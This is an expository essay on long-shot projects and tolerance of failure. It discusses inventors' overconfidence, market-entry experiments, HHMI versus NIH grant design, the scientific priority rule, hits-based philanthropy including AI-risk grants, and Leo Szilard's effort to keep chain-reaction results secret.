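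The last reason is that an inventor can stop whenever she likes. Gustavo Manso makes a similar point in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016): entrepreneurs can try running a business, find out whether they are good at it, and go back to a job if they are not. Suppose a prototype costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the inventor can spend $20,000 to bring it to market and take in $60,000. If she had to commit to the whole plan at the start, she would pay $21,000 for a 10% chance of $60,000 and lose $15,000 on average. If she can stop when the prototype fails, she risks $1,000 for a 10% chance of a $40,000 profit and gains $3,000 on average.

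This is a good reason to begin, but a weaker one for continuing after a D, which is the kind of bad news that should lead her to use her option to quit. She should go on only if the next step is cheap and she will learn something from it that the analysts could not tell her. An inventor who spends a second $10,000 after advice to stop doesn't seem to be doing that. The option to quit doesn't improve the average return of 11.4% either, because Åstebro's inventors were all free to stop early and that figure already includes whatever this saved them.

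Cummer's staff wondered whether to give their advice more firmly, because the rejected inventions so rarely sold. But they worried that people who simply stopped would not learn things that might help them later. This learning is a sixth reason to carry on. An inventor whose first product fails may do better with her second because of what she learned, and a study that follows one invention at a time cannot detect that benefit.

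### The market-entry experiment

Experiments can separate some of these motives in ways that surveys can't. In the best-known one, *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) examined whether people start too many businesses because they overrate their own ability or for some other reason, such as a liking for risk.

About a dozen students played a game over many rounds. At the start of each round, the experimenters announced the capacity of a market, meaning the number of businesses it could support. Each player then decided privately whether to enter, and forecast how many of the others would. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost. The experimenters ranked those who entered. If the capacity was four, the top four shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. So if nine people entered, the five losers lost $50 in total, and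 the entrants as a group broke even. If more than nine entered, the group lost money.

Chance decided the ranking in some rounds. In others, the ranking depended on how well the players did on a quiz or a set of puzzles, which they took only after deciding which rounds to enter. Players who think they are better than the others should enter more often when skill decides, while those who simply like risk, or a small chance of a large prize, have no obvious reason to enter one kind of round more often.

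More players entered when skill decided the outcome. The difference was largest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that their skill at trivia would affect their earnings. In those groups, so many people entered the skill rounds that entrants usually lost money overall. Their forecasts suggest that they expected the average entrant to lose, but entered anyway because they thought they would do better than average.

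Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake reference group neglect. A player who is good at trivia knows she beats most people but forgets that the others in the room also volunteered because they are good at trivia. An inventor could make the same mistake by comparing his idea with what his neighbours could come up with, when his competitors are other inventors.

Later experiments have complicated the result. Grieco and Hogarth think that people may enter the skill rounds because they prefer to bet on something they know about, even if they don't overestimate their ability. A football fan might rather bet on a match than on a roulette wheel with the same odds. Their experiment supported this explanation, which doesn't involve overconfidence, although it also found reference group neglect. A player who would have entered out of overconfidence should change her mind if she learns her true rank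 before deciding, whereas one who likes betting on her own knowledge may enter anyway.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. When a market looked hard, people seemed to focus on how badly they would do and forget that everyone else would find it just as hard.

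This matters for long shots because most of them look hard. If the result carries over from the laboratory, we should expect a shortage of people attempting things that are widely known to be difficult, and the inventors would be an exception. They may not have thought their work was hard. Far more people believe they could design a better kitchen gadget than believe they could build a better jet engine.

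### The odds that founders give themselves

The 1999 experiment used students and small stakes. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed people with much more to lose. In spring 1985 they asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to estimate the odds that their business would succeed. Most had started their firm, and about 30% had bought it. Half had invested at least $20,000, and half were working 60 hours a week or more.

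On average, the owners gave themselves 8.1 chances in 10. A third put their chances at 10 in 10. When asked about "any business like yours", they gave an average of 5.9. About 68% thought their own odds were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses would still have the same owner after five years.

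The comparison with those studies is a little unfair, because the survey did not define success, and an owner who sells at a profit after three years has not really failed. The typical owner had also been in business for a year, so the survey missed firms that had closed within months. Neither problem explains why the owners rated their own firms so much higher than similar ones. A few must have been right, but two-thirds of a broad cross-section of small businesses are unlikely to be well ahead of similar ones.

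The more damaging finding is that badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues examined nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own odds of success.

The survey gives only limited support to Yudkowsky's claim that people need to expect about a 70% chance of success. Although 81% of the owners gave themselves at least that chance, the survey reached only people who had already committed themselves. Cooper and colleagues suspect that much of the optimism came afterwards, because people tend to talk up an option once they have chosen it. If so, the owners may have started with much lower estimates. Nearly a fifth were also running their businesses even though they put their odds below 70%.

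Even people asked before they decide might not judge their odds impartially. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, find that overconfidence can arise while someone is still deciding. As she begins to lean towards one option, she reads new information as more favourable to it than it is, so she is too confident by the time she decides. To give an impartial estimate, a founder would have to judge her odds before she began to favour an option.

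### When overconfidence pays

Cooper and colleagues point out that the owners' optimism may have made a 60-hour week easier to bear, and that the extra work may have improved their chances. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give a more exact version of this idea in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002). In their model, overconfidence can help people whose willpower is weak.

Suppose an inventor has a 30% chance of a success she values at 100, but it requires tedious work whose unpleasantness she rates at 20. The expected benefit is 30, so the work is worth doing, and she can see that in advance. But when the day comes, the tedium is immediate and the reward is far off. If she then counts future benefits at half their real value, the expected benefit seems to be only 15, and she doesn't do the work. If she believed her chance was 60%, it would seem to be 30, and she would.

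In this example, doubling her chances exactly cancels her habit of halving the reward. If her real chance were 15%, the work would not be worth doing. She would believe that her chance was 30%, the reward would again look like 15, and she would stay away. An inventor who believes in a 60% chance whatever the evidence says would do the work in both cases, even though it is not worth doing at 15%. So helpful overconfidence has to rise and fall with the real odds. The confidence of the owners in the 1985 survey did not, at least as far as those odds depended on how well prepared they were.

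The exaggeration also has to match how much the person undervalues future benefits. If a project is only just worth doing, someone who needs to believe it has a 70% chance of success when the real chance is 7% must be valuing future benefits at a tenth of their worth, and few people are that short-sighted about work they care about.

Someone who is motivated by a false belief must also maintain it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people do this partly by avoiding or forgetting bad news, but someone who knows that she forgets her failures has a reason to distrust her own confidence. The Canadian inventors don't quite fit this account, because they had paid for an expert opinion that was likely to be discouraging. They may have protected their confidence afterwards. Adomdza found that people who had spent more time on an invention were more likely to discount the advice.

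In that model overconfidence benefits the person who has it, whereas *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) describes how it can benefit everybody else. The paper starts from the premise that sensible people often copy one another, and that a group learns very little when its members do this.

In a simple example, engineers take turns choosing between two materials, only one of which is any good. Each runs a private test that is right 60% of the time, and can see the earlier engineers' choices but not their test results. The first two follow their own tests and choose the same material. The third engineer's test favours the other one, but she should follow the first two because their two tests outweigh hers. The fourth should also follow them, whatever his own test shows, because he can't infer the third engineer's test result from her choice. The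 same is true of everyone after him, so even a hundred more tests would go unused. Before any tests are run, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two engineers will both be wrong and everyone else will follow them.

Now suppose the third engineer is overconfident and trusts her own test over the other two. Given all three results, her choice has a 40% chance of being right, while following the others would have given her 60%. But her choice reveals her test result to the fourth engineer, giving him better evidence than if she had followed the others. A few people like her can save the whole line from a mistake. If everyone were like her, though, nobody would learn from anyone else, and each engineer would be right only 60% of the time.

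Inventors who ignore expert advice may also provide information that helps the group. If analysts wrongly dismiss a whole type of product and every inventor believes them, nobody will discover the mistake. The 30 inventions that made sales despite a D or an E are evidence of where the analysts went wrong, and the inventors who continued and failed paid for much of the search. But the group benefits only if others learn what happened. Everyone in the line sees an engineer pick an unpopular material, while an inventor who works alone and gives up may leave no record of what she tried.

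This argument holds even if the third engineer judges her chances correctly. If choosing the right material is worth 100 to her, going her own way lowers her expected payoff by 20, and the rest of the line could pay her 20 to do it knowing the odds. An institution that tolerates failure makes much the same offer.

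## Paying scientists to take risks: two American grant schemes compared

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. The third was an attempt to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, and they thought it had almost no chance of working because the new DNA would have to find its matching sequence in the whole genome. They gave him the grant but strongly recommended that he drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it, knowing that he would lose his funding if it didn't produce strong results in time. It did, and in 1984 the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

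Capecchi ignored discouraging advice, as about half of the discouraged Canadian inventors did, and we hear about him because he succeeded. We can't tell from his story how many other scientists ignored similar advice and lost their laboratories. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked whether more scientists would take such gambles if failure did not put their funding at risk. They compared scientists on NIH grants with scientists whose funder tolerates failure.

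### How the schemes differ

That funder is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that appoints scientists as "investigators" and pays for their research while they stay at their universities. Scientists cannot apply, because universities nominate them. The usual NIH grant, the R01, differs in almost every respect.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three to five years | Typically five years, usually renewed at least once |
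| What the money is for | A particular project | A person, who can change projects |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed review | Funding stops | Funding runs down over two years |
| Feedback | Varies in quality | Detailed comments from leading scientists |

HHMI's first review is more lenient than its second. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term, and 28% of the rest lost it at the end of the second. Publishing more papers, or more highly cited ones, made no detectable difference to a scientist's chance of passing the first review, but it helped considerably at the second. HHMI asks investigators to submit only their five best papers from the past five years. The average investigator publishes 29 in that time, so the other 24 need not count against her if they are disappointing.

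### Finding a fair comparison

HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, so a comparison with ordinary NIH grantees would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared the 73 investigators who joined from 1993 to 1995 and stayed in the programme voluntarily with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young life scientists. The prizes were small, so the winners still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, chiefly from the NIH.

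Even these two groups were not evenly matched. Before their appointment, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, while the prize winners had published 3.7. So the researchers used each scientist's record to estimate their chance of becoming an investigator. They dropped four investigators whose records no prize winner matched, and 45 prize winners with hardly any chance of appointment. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. In their preferred method, a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so a fixed difference in talent should cancel out.

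By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the top 5% by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The investigators also moved further from their old topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work. For the first three years the two groups published at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, when many NIH grants would already have come up for renewal.

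If the investigators were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and they report that investigators had 35% more flops. But investigators published more papers of every kind, which weakens this as evidence of risk-taking. With the prize winners weighted the same way for both measures, investigators published about 26% more papers and 31% more flops, so flops were only a slightly larger share of their work. Without weighting, the two groups had almost the same number of flops, 3.48 and 3.45 per scientist. The researchers also counted papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field, but that difference was too uncertain to mean much. Papers are also a poor record of failure, since many failed experiments never lead to one.

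### What selection could still explain

The weighting corrects for differences that show up in a scientist's record, but HHMI's judges also studied each candidate's plans. If the judges are good at spotting people who are about to try something new, those people might have produced the same hits and flops with NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues think this is unlikely, because similar panels chose the prize winners and the two groups had worked on equally novel topics beforehand. However, the HHMI panel had several more years of work to judge than the prize panels, which chose people at the very start of their careers.

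The investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. They may also have had better assistants. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the same early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained only 90. Ambitious young researchers who like risk might well seek out an HHMI laboratory, in which case part of the effect comes from who joined the laboratory rather than how its head responded to the funding terms.

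Even if the effect is real, we can't tell from the comparison which features of HHMI funding matter, because HHMI offers long terms, freedom, expert feedback and a gentle first review together. We need a theory of why these features should matter to separate them.

### Why early failure should be cheap

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who either succeeds or fails in each of two periods. She can use a conventional method, whose chance of success she knows, or try a new one, whose chance she doesn't know. The new method looks worse at first, but one success with it would make it look better than the conventional one.

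Say the conventional method works half the time. There is an even chance that the new method is a good one, which works 80% of the time, and otherwise it never works. Her first attempt with it therefore has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, she uses it again, and if it fails, she goes back to the conventional method. Her average number of successes is

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

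compared with 1.00 if she uses the conventional method twice. The new method is barely worth trying here, but over ten periods the same plan brings about six successes, compared with five, because she can go on using a good method once she has found it.

Now suppose her employer pays her for each success but fires her if she fails in the first period. She loses the last term in the sum, so the new method brings her only 0.72 successes. The conventional method brings 0.75, so she chooses it.

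Her employer could promise not to fire her, but then she might do no work. Manso's solution is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. We can see why by working out how likely each record is under the two plans.

| First period, second period | Conventional method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 32% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 8% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
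| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

An employer who wants people to explore should pay little for an early success followed by a failure, because workers who play safe are three times as likely to produce that record as workers who explore. In Manso's best scheme for encouraging exploration, a worker with that record earns less than one who fails first and succeeds later, and less than one who fails twice. But rewarding failure is difficult because an idle worker will also fail repeatedly. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help or hurt, because it discourages both idleness and exploration.

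HHMI's lenient first review and stricter second one come close to this scheme. Laboratory evidence also supports it, and avoids the problem that HHMI's judges chose whom to fund. Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, found that people whose pay rewarded later success without penalizing early failure explored more and were more likely to discover a new business strategy than people on ordinary performance pay or a fixed wage. Since a fixed wage doesn't penalize failure at all, tolerating failure does not seem to be enough by itself.

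### Why scientists settle for safer work

Scientists largely decide whom to hire, promote and honour. If tolerating failure leads to better science, it is puzzling that they don't tolerate it more. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that scientists have a good reason not to, because the scientific community can see what a person published but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was. A scientist with nothing to show for three years may have attempted something very difficult or may have been lazy.

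If all scientists received the same reward, none would have a reason to work hard. So the community has to give larger rewards to those who publish than to those who don't, which penalises anyone whose project is likely to fail. It could offset this penalty with very large rewards for great discoveries, but then a scientist's livelihood would depend heavily on luck. Most scientists would rather avoid that risk, so they choose more equal rewards and accept that their colleagues will do safer work.

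In the paper's numerical example, a scientist who works as hard as possible on a project with risk *r* has a 1 − *r* chance of publishing anything. If she does publish, the result is worth *r* on average. Her expected contribution is then

*r*(1 − *r*)

which is greatest when *r* is one half, at 0.25. A planner who cared mainly about progress could set rewards that led scientists to choose this level of risk. Under the rewards that scientists prefer, they take less risk and work less hard, and the average contribution falls to about 0.203. So science loses almost a fifth of its possible output, but the scientists are better off. They would be happiest of all if the community could observe their choices. It would then pay everyone who did the agreed work the same amount, whatever came of it, and they would produce the full 0.25.

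In the model, all scientists are alike and each attempts one project, whereas a real scientist can keep a safe project going alongside a risky one. The model also assumes that science would progress faster if people took more risks. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, a response to Gross and Bergstrom, Curry is not sure that this is true. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) finds that unusual research strategies are more common among prize winners and the most cited papers than among typical scientists and papers. But this could be true even if such strategies were a poor choice on average, because scientists who try them and fail don't win prizes.

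Reviewers seem to mark down unusual work. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a 2016 experiment by Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to research proposals at random, and the highly novel ones got lower scores. Random assignment rules out the explanation that novel proposals went to harsher evaluators, but those proposals may have been worse and deserved their lower scores.

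One remedy is to give more credit for risky work that succeeds. In the simulations of *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), increasing this credit makes risk-taking laboratories more likely to displace cautious ones. But someone would have to identify which successes had been risky, and that is hard to do afterwards, when a lucky guess may look the same as a sound plan.

HHMI partly solves this problem by examining investigators' work more closely. Its first reviewers ask whether an investigator has taken on new projects with uncertain payoffs, and she has to defend her work in front of them. The institute can then see some of her effort and risk-taking, and reward her for more than her results. These reviews also take up a lot of leading scientists' time, which is one reason Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the programme could grow much without getting worse. They also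 warn that what works for exceptional scientists may not work for everyone else.

### Fifty projects at 5%

A funder can afford to be more patient than the people it funds because it has more than one project. Suppose each of 50 projects has a 5% chance of success. A scientist who spends ten years on one of them will probably have nothing to show for it. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

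1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the funder can be fairly confident of a success, and on average it will get two or three. It could pay all 50 scientists a steady salary and keep the risk for itself. Each scientist would still have to accept that her own project will probably fail, but she would not have to bet her mortgage on it.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose all 50 projects are attempts to treat a disease by blocking the same protein, and there is only a 50% chance that the protein causes the disease. If it does, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance, and the average number of successes is still two or three. But the chance of at least one success is now

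0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.50

and funding another thousand projects of the same kind would not raise it above 50%. A funder who looked at the projects one at a time would never notice, because there is nothing wrong with the estimate for any one of them.

Whether this matters depends on what the successes are worth. If each one saves a thousand lives regardless of the others, the funder should care only about the average number of successes, which has not changed. If the first treatment provides most of the benefit, the funder has lost a great deal. It could recover some of that loss by putting 25 of the projects on a second protein that is just as likely to be the cause, independently of the first, which would raise the chance of at least one success to about 71%.

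### Who works on the less likely approach?

The second protein is worth some effort even if it is less promising than the first. But if every scientist works on whatever is most likely to succeed, they will all choose the first. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a desire for personal credit can lead scientists to divide themselves among different projects. Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who was about to make it gets little or nothing.

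If ten equally good laboratories are looking for a treatment and all work on the first protein, there is a 60% chance that one of them finds a treatment, so each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. A laboratory that switches to the second protein does better, because it has a 10% chance of success there and no competition. Others follow until seven are left on the first protein, with a 55% chance between them, and three are on the second, with a 24% chance. Each laboratory then has about an 8% chance of getting the credit, leaving aside the cases in which both approaches succeed, and none gains by moving. If the two approaches are independent, the chance that somebody finds a treatment has risen from 60% to about 66%, even if each laboratory cared only about getting the credit.

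Strevens treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of dividing people and money among research programmes, and thinks the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, often does this well. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so it makes sense that the rule gives scientists little reason to pursue one, even though it seems unfair to someone who comes second by a week.

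Kitcher went further. *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on his argument, quotes him as suggesting that "vices from greed to fraud" may be useful to science. In the essay's view, Kitcher would expect fear of a ruined career to keep most glory-seekers honest.

Each laboratory in the example has to know how promising both approaches are and how many others have chosen each one. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got very different behaviour. They conclude that the models cannot support the claim that the priority rule divides scientists among approaches in the best way. The rule may still put more people on neglected approaches than there would otherwise be.

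Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking earlier findings, because it gives little credit for repeating an experiment. This is particularly bad for a funder with many projects. If a funder has 50 projects that all rest on one finding about a protein, repeating that experiment may be worth more than any one of the projects, but hardly anyone will want to do it for the credit.

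The priority rule, which gives credit to whoever is first, doesn't make scientists more willing to take risks with their careers, either. It can move a laboratory from a crowded approach to an empty one that offers the same chance of credit, but each of the ten laboratories still has only about an 8% chance. A scientist who needs to publish within three years may prefer a different problem, so somebody may still have to pay scientists to join a risky search.

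### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, has applied the same reasoning to charity. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that the best philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes outweigh many failures. At an event held by Open Philanthropy (2017), he compared this to venture capital, where nine companies out of ten might fail and the tenth might make up for them.

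Karnofsky based this partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that these cases might be misleading because nobody had counted the failures, but replied that they come from a short list of prominent philanthropists, not from thousands of obscure ones. That reduces the concern, but each of those philanthropists may have made many other grants that failed.

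Some of his advice resembles HHMI's practice. He would rather support strong leaders with few or no conditions than hire unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder likes. He also wanted the person who knew most about a subject to make most of the decisions, because a large committee will usually settle on something everyone can defend. He did not want staff to insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or avoid controversy, because those rules also favour projects that are easy to defend and would probably have excluded the greatest successes at the start.

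He also would not go to great lengths to avoid intellectual "bubbles", groups of like-minded people who reinforce one another's views. Many of Open Philanthropy's advisers and grantees were friends of its staff, and he thought that excluding them would mean losing some of the best ideas. A funder with many projects is most exposed here, because if its staff, advisers and grantees all share a mistaken assumption, the grants can fail together, like the 50 projects on one protein.

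Karnofsky recognised the danger and listed safeguards against it. Staff should tell decision-makers about their relationships with possible grantees and consider how those relationships might distort their judgment. They should look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the most important issues for themselves, and consult colleagues without such ties. He also recommended thinking about how much damage a project could do if it proved misguided.

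These are sensible precautions, but the funder's own staff carry out nearly all of them. A colleague without a personal tie to the grantee may still share the assumption the grant depends on. Outsiders can't do much to help, because the published explanations would, as Karnofsky warned, often be incomplete and unconvincing. In August 2017 the organisation also stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees.

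*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post by someone more sympathetic to charities with well-measured results, asks for a count of successful grants and offers $1,500 towards a study. The request is fair, because a funder that expects 90% of its grants to fail can explain away almost any single failure, but not all of them. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 grants will all fail about 12% of the time, and 50 will all fail only about once in 200 times. A long run of failures would therefore be strong evidence that the funder had overestimated its chances, or that its grants relied on the same assumption.

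This test is much harder to apply to AI safety. Open Philanthropy was already working on the risks of advanced AI in 2016, and Karnofsky cited those risks as an example of a subject the staff had thought about too much to document all their reasons. A hit here might be a catastrophe that never happens. As of 2026 no such catastrophe has happened, but that would also be true if the grants had been useless and the danger had not yet arrived. A funder can look at intermediate results, such as papers, but Gross and Bergstrom's argument suggests that if it rewards researchers mainly for those, they will choose projects that reliably produce papers.

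The grants may also depend on the same assumptions. If 50 research groups all expect dangerous systems to work much like today's language models, and those systems turn out to work very differently, most of the research could become useless at once. So it may be worth funding a few groups that expect something else, even if the funder thinks they are probably wrong.

Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst case also matters more here than in the protein example, where a failed project wastes only time and money. A grant that speeds up the development of dangerous systems could be worse than no grant. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by some amount and a 5% chance of increasing it by twice as much. Its expected value is zero, however large that amount is.

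## Szilard's campaign over the nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In 1933 nobody was paying scientists to look for a nuclear chain reaction. That September, newspapers reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he was thinking about it on a walk when a red light stopped him, and that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed the street.

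His idea relied on neutrons, which have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If an atom of some element released two neutrons after absorbing one, those two could set off two more atoms, which would set off four, and so on. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had recently read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could see that such a reaction might be used in weapons.

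### Five years without a suitable element

Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave this way. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had the wrong mass for helium. He considered testing all 92 elements, but thought it would be boring and hoped to raise money to hire someone else to do it. None of the physicists he approached was enthusiastic. In December 1938, after experiments with indium had also failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw a patent he had applied for in 1934.

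Szilard had asked the British government to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. Szilard later said he had read Wells and did not want the idea to become public. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, instead says he thinks Szilard wanted military officials to examine the idea and pay for research on it, which they did not do.

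Katja Grace conducted the interview in 2014 for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She was studying whether Szilard's campaign was a useful precedent for early work on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, including that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

The officials had good reasons to ignore Szilard's patent. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, it does not describe a bomb, or really even a reactor. In one proposed reaction, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth without increasing their number. The reaction also requires pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. A reader objected that Rutherford had suggested such pairs in 1920. Even so, Wellerstein thinks a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank.

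In 1935 Szilard proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on physicists' papers and interviews, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected resistance, and wrote to Lindemann that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

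### Fermi's 10%

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in the United States, learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. He realised at once that the fragments should release more neutrons. Many of his earlier ideas had been wrong, but they had prepared him to see that this might be the reaction he had been looking for.

Szilard thought physicists should hide any such discovery from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to discuss it with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", so the two of them went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave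 him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

This account comes from Szilard, whose wife recorded some of his conversations with visitors around 1960. He was present, but he was recalling other people's words two decades later, in a story that makes him look good. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, a post by Yudkowsky, quotes nearly the same words. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about AI risk, adds that Fermi reconsidered, but Szilard recalled that their positions stayed the same throughout. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

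Rabi did not dispute Fermi's estimate of 10%, but they disagreed about what to do at those odds. The later success of the chain reaction does not show that the estimate was too low. Rabi's medical comparison is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but the case for secrecy also depended on whether secrecy would work. Secrecy could prevent a German bomb only if a chain reaction was possible, a bomb was practical, Germany could build one in time, and secrecy would stop it from doing so. If the first condition had a probability of 10% and each of the others had a probability of one in three, given those before it, the chance that secrecy would make the difference was about one in 270, which could still be enough to justify delaying a few papers.

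It was also cheap to find out whether the first step was possible. Szilard asked wealthy friends for money, but they wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy friend lent him $2,000, which he used to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia. Fermi borrowed their neutron source and detected the neutrons too. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

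### Who agreed to withhold their results

The only other group doing a similar experiment was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard had written to him on 2 February, saying that physicists in New York might want to restrict publication and that he would cable if they reached a decision. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission research, but not secrecy. As the weeks passed without a cable, the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

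The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

They then learned that the Paris group had published its discovery that fission released neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. They asked George Pegram, the head of the physics department, to decide.

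While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Hans Halban, a friend in Joliot's group. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

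Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, agreed to support the plan. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined too. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist they approached, had little faith in the plan. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports Teller's recollection that Bohr insisted nobody would ever produce nuclear energy. Bohr nevertheless drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing, though he apparently did not send it straight away.

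Around 5 April the Paris group replied that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that the Washington work concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron. In his final reply, Joliot said he thought they should publish. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

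Pegram then decided that the Columbia physicists should publish as well. Szilard later learned that a misunderstanding had contributed to this decision. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist, after getting him to promise secrecy.

*Nature* published the French estimate on 22 April. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks the publication may have helped start Soviet research too.

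### How one refusal ended the agreement

The agreement was a stag hunt that needed every hunter. Suppose that a successful secret is worth 10 to each laboratory, and publishing is worth 4 whatever the others do. A laboratory that stays silent while another publishes gets −2, because it loses both the secret and the credit. If *p* is the probability that all the others stay silent, a laboratory should stay silent when

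10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 4

that is, when *p* is at least 50%. If there are five other laboratories and they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to stay silent. Once Joliot refused, *p* was zero for everyone else, however worried they were about a German bomb.

Szilard's group tried to protect credit for discoveries so that physicists would lose less by staying silent. If that raised the payoff of −2 to 2, a laboratory would need only a 25% chance that all the others stayed silent, or about 76% for each, to justify staying silent itself. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names.

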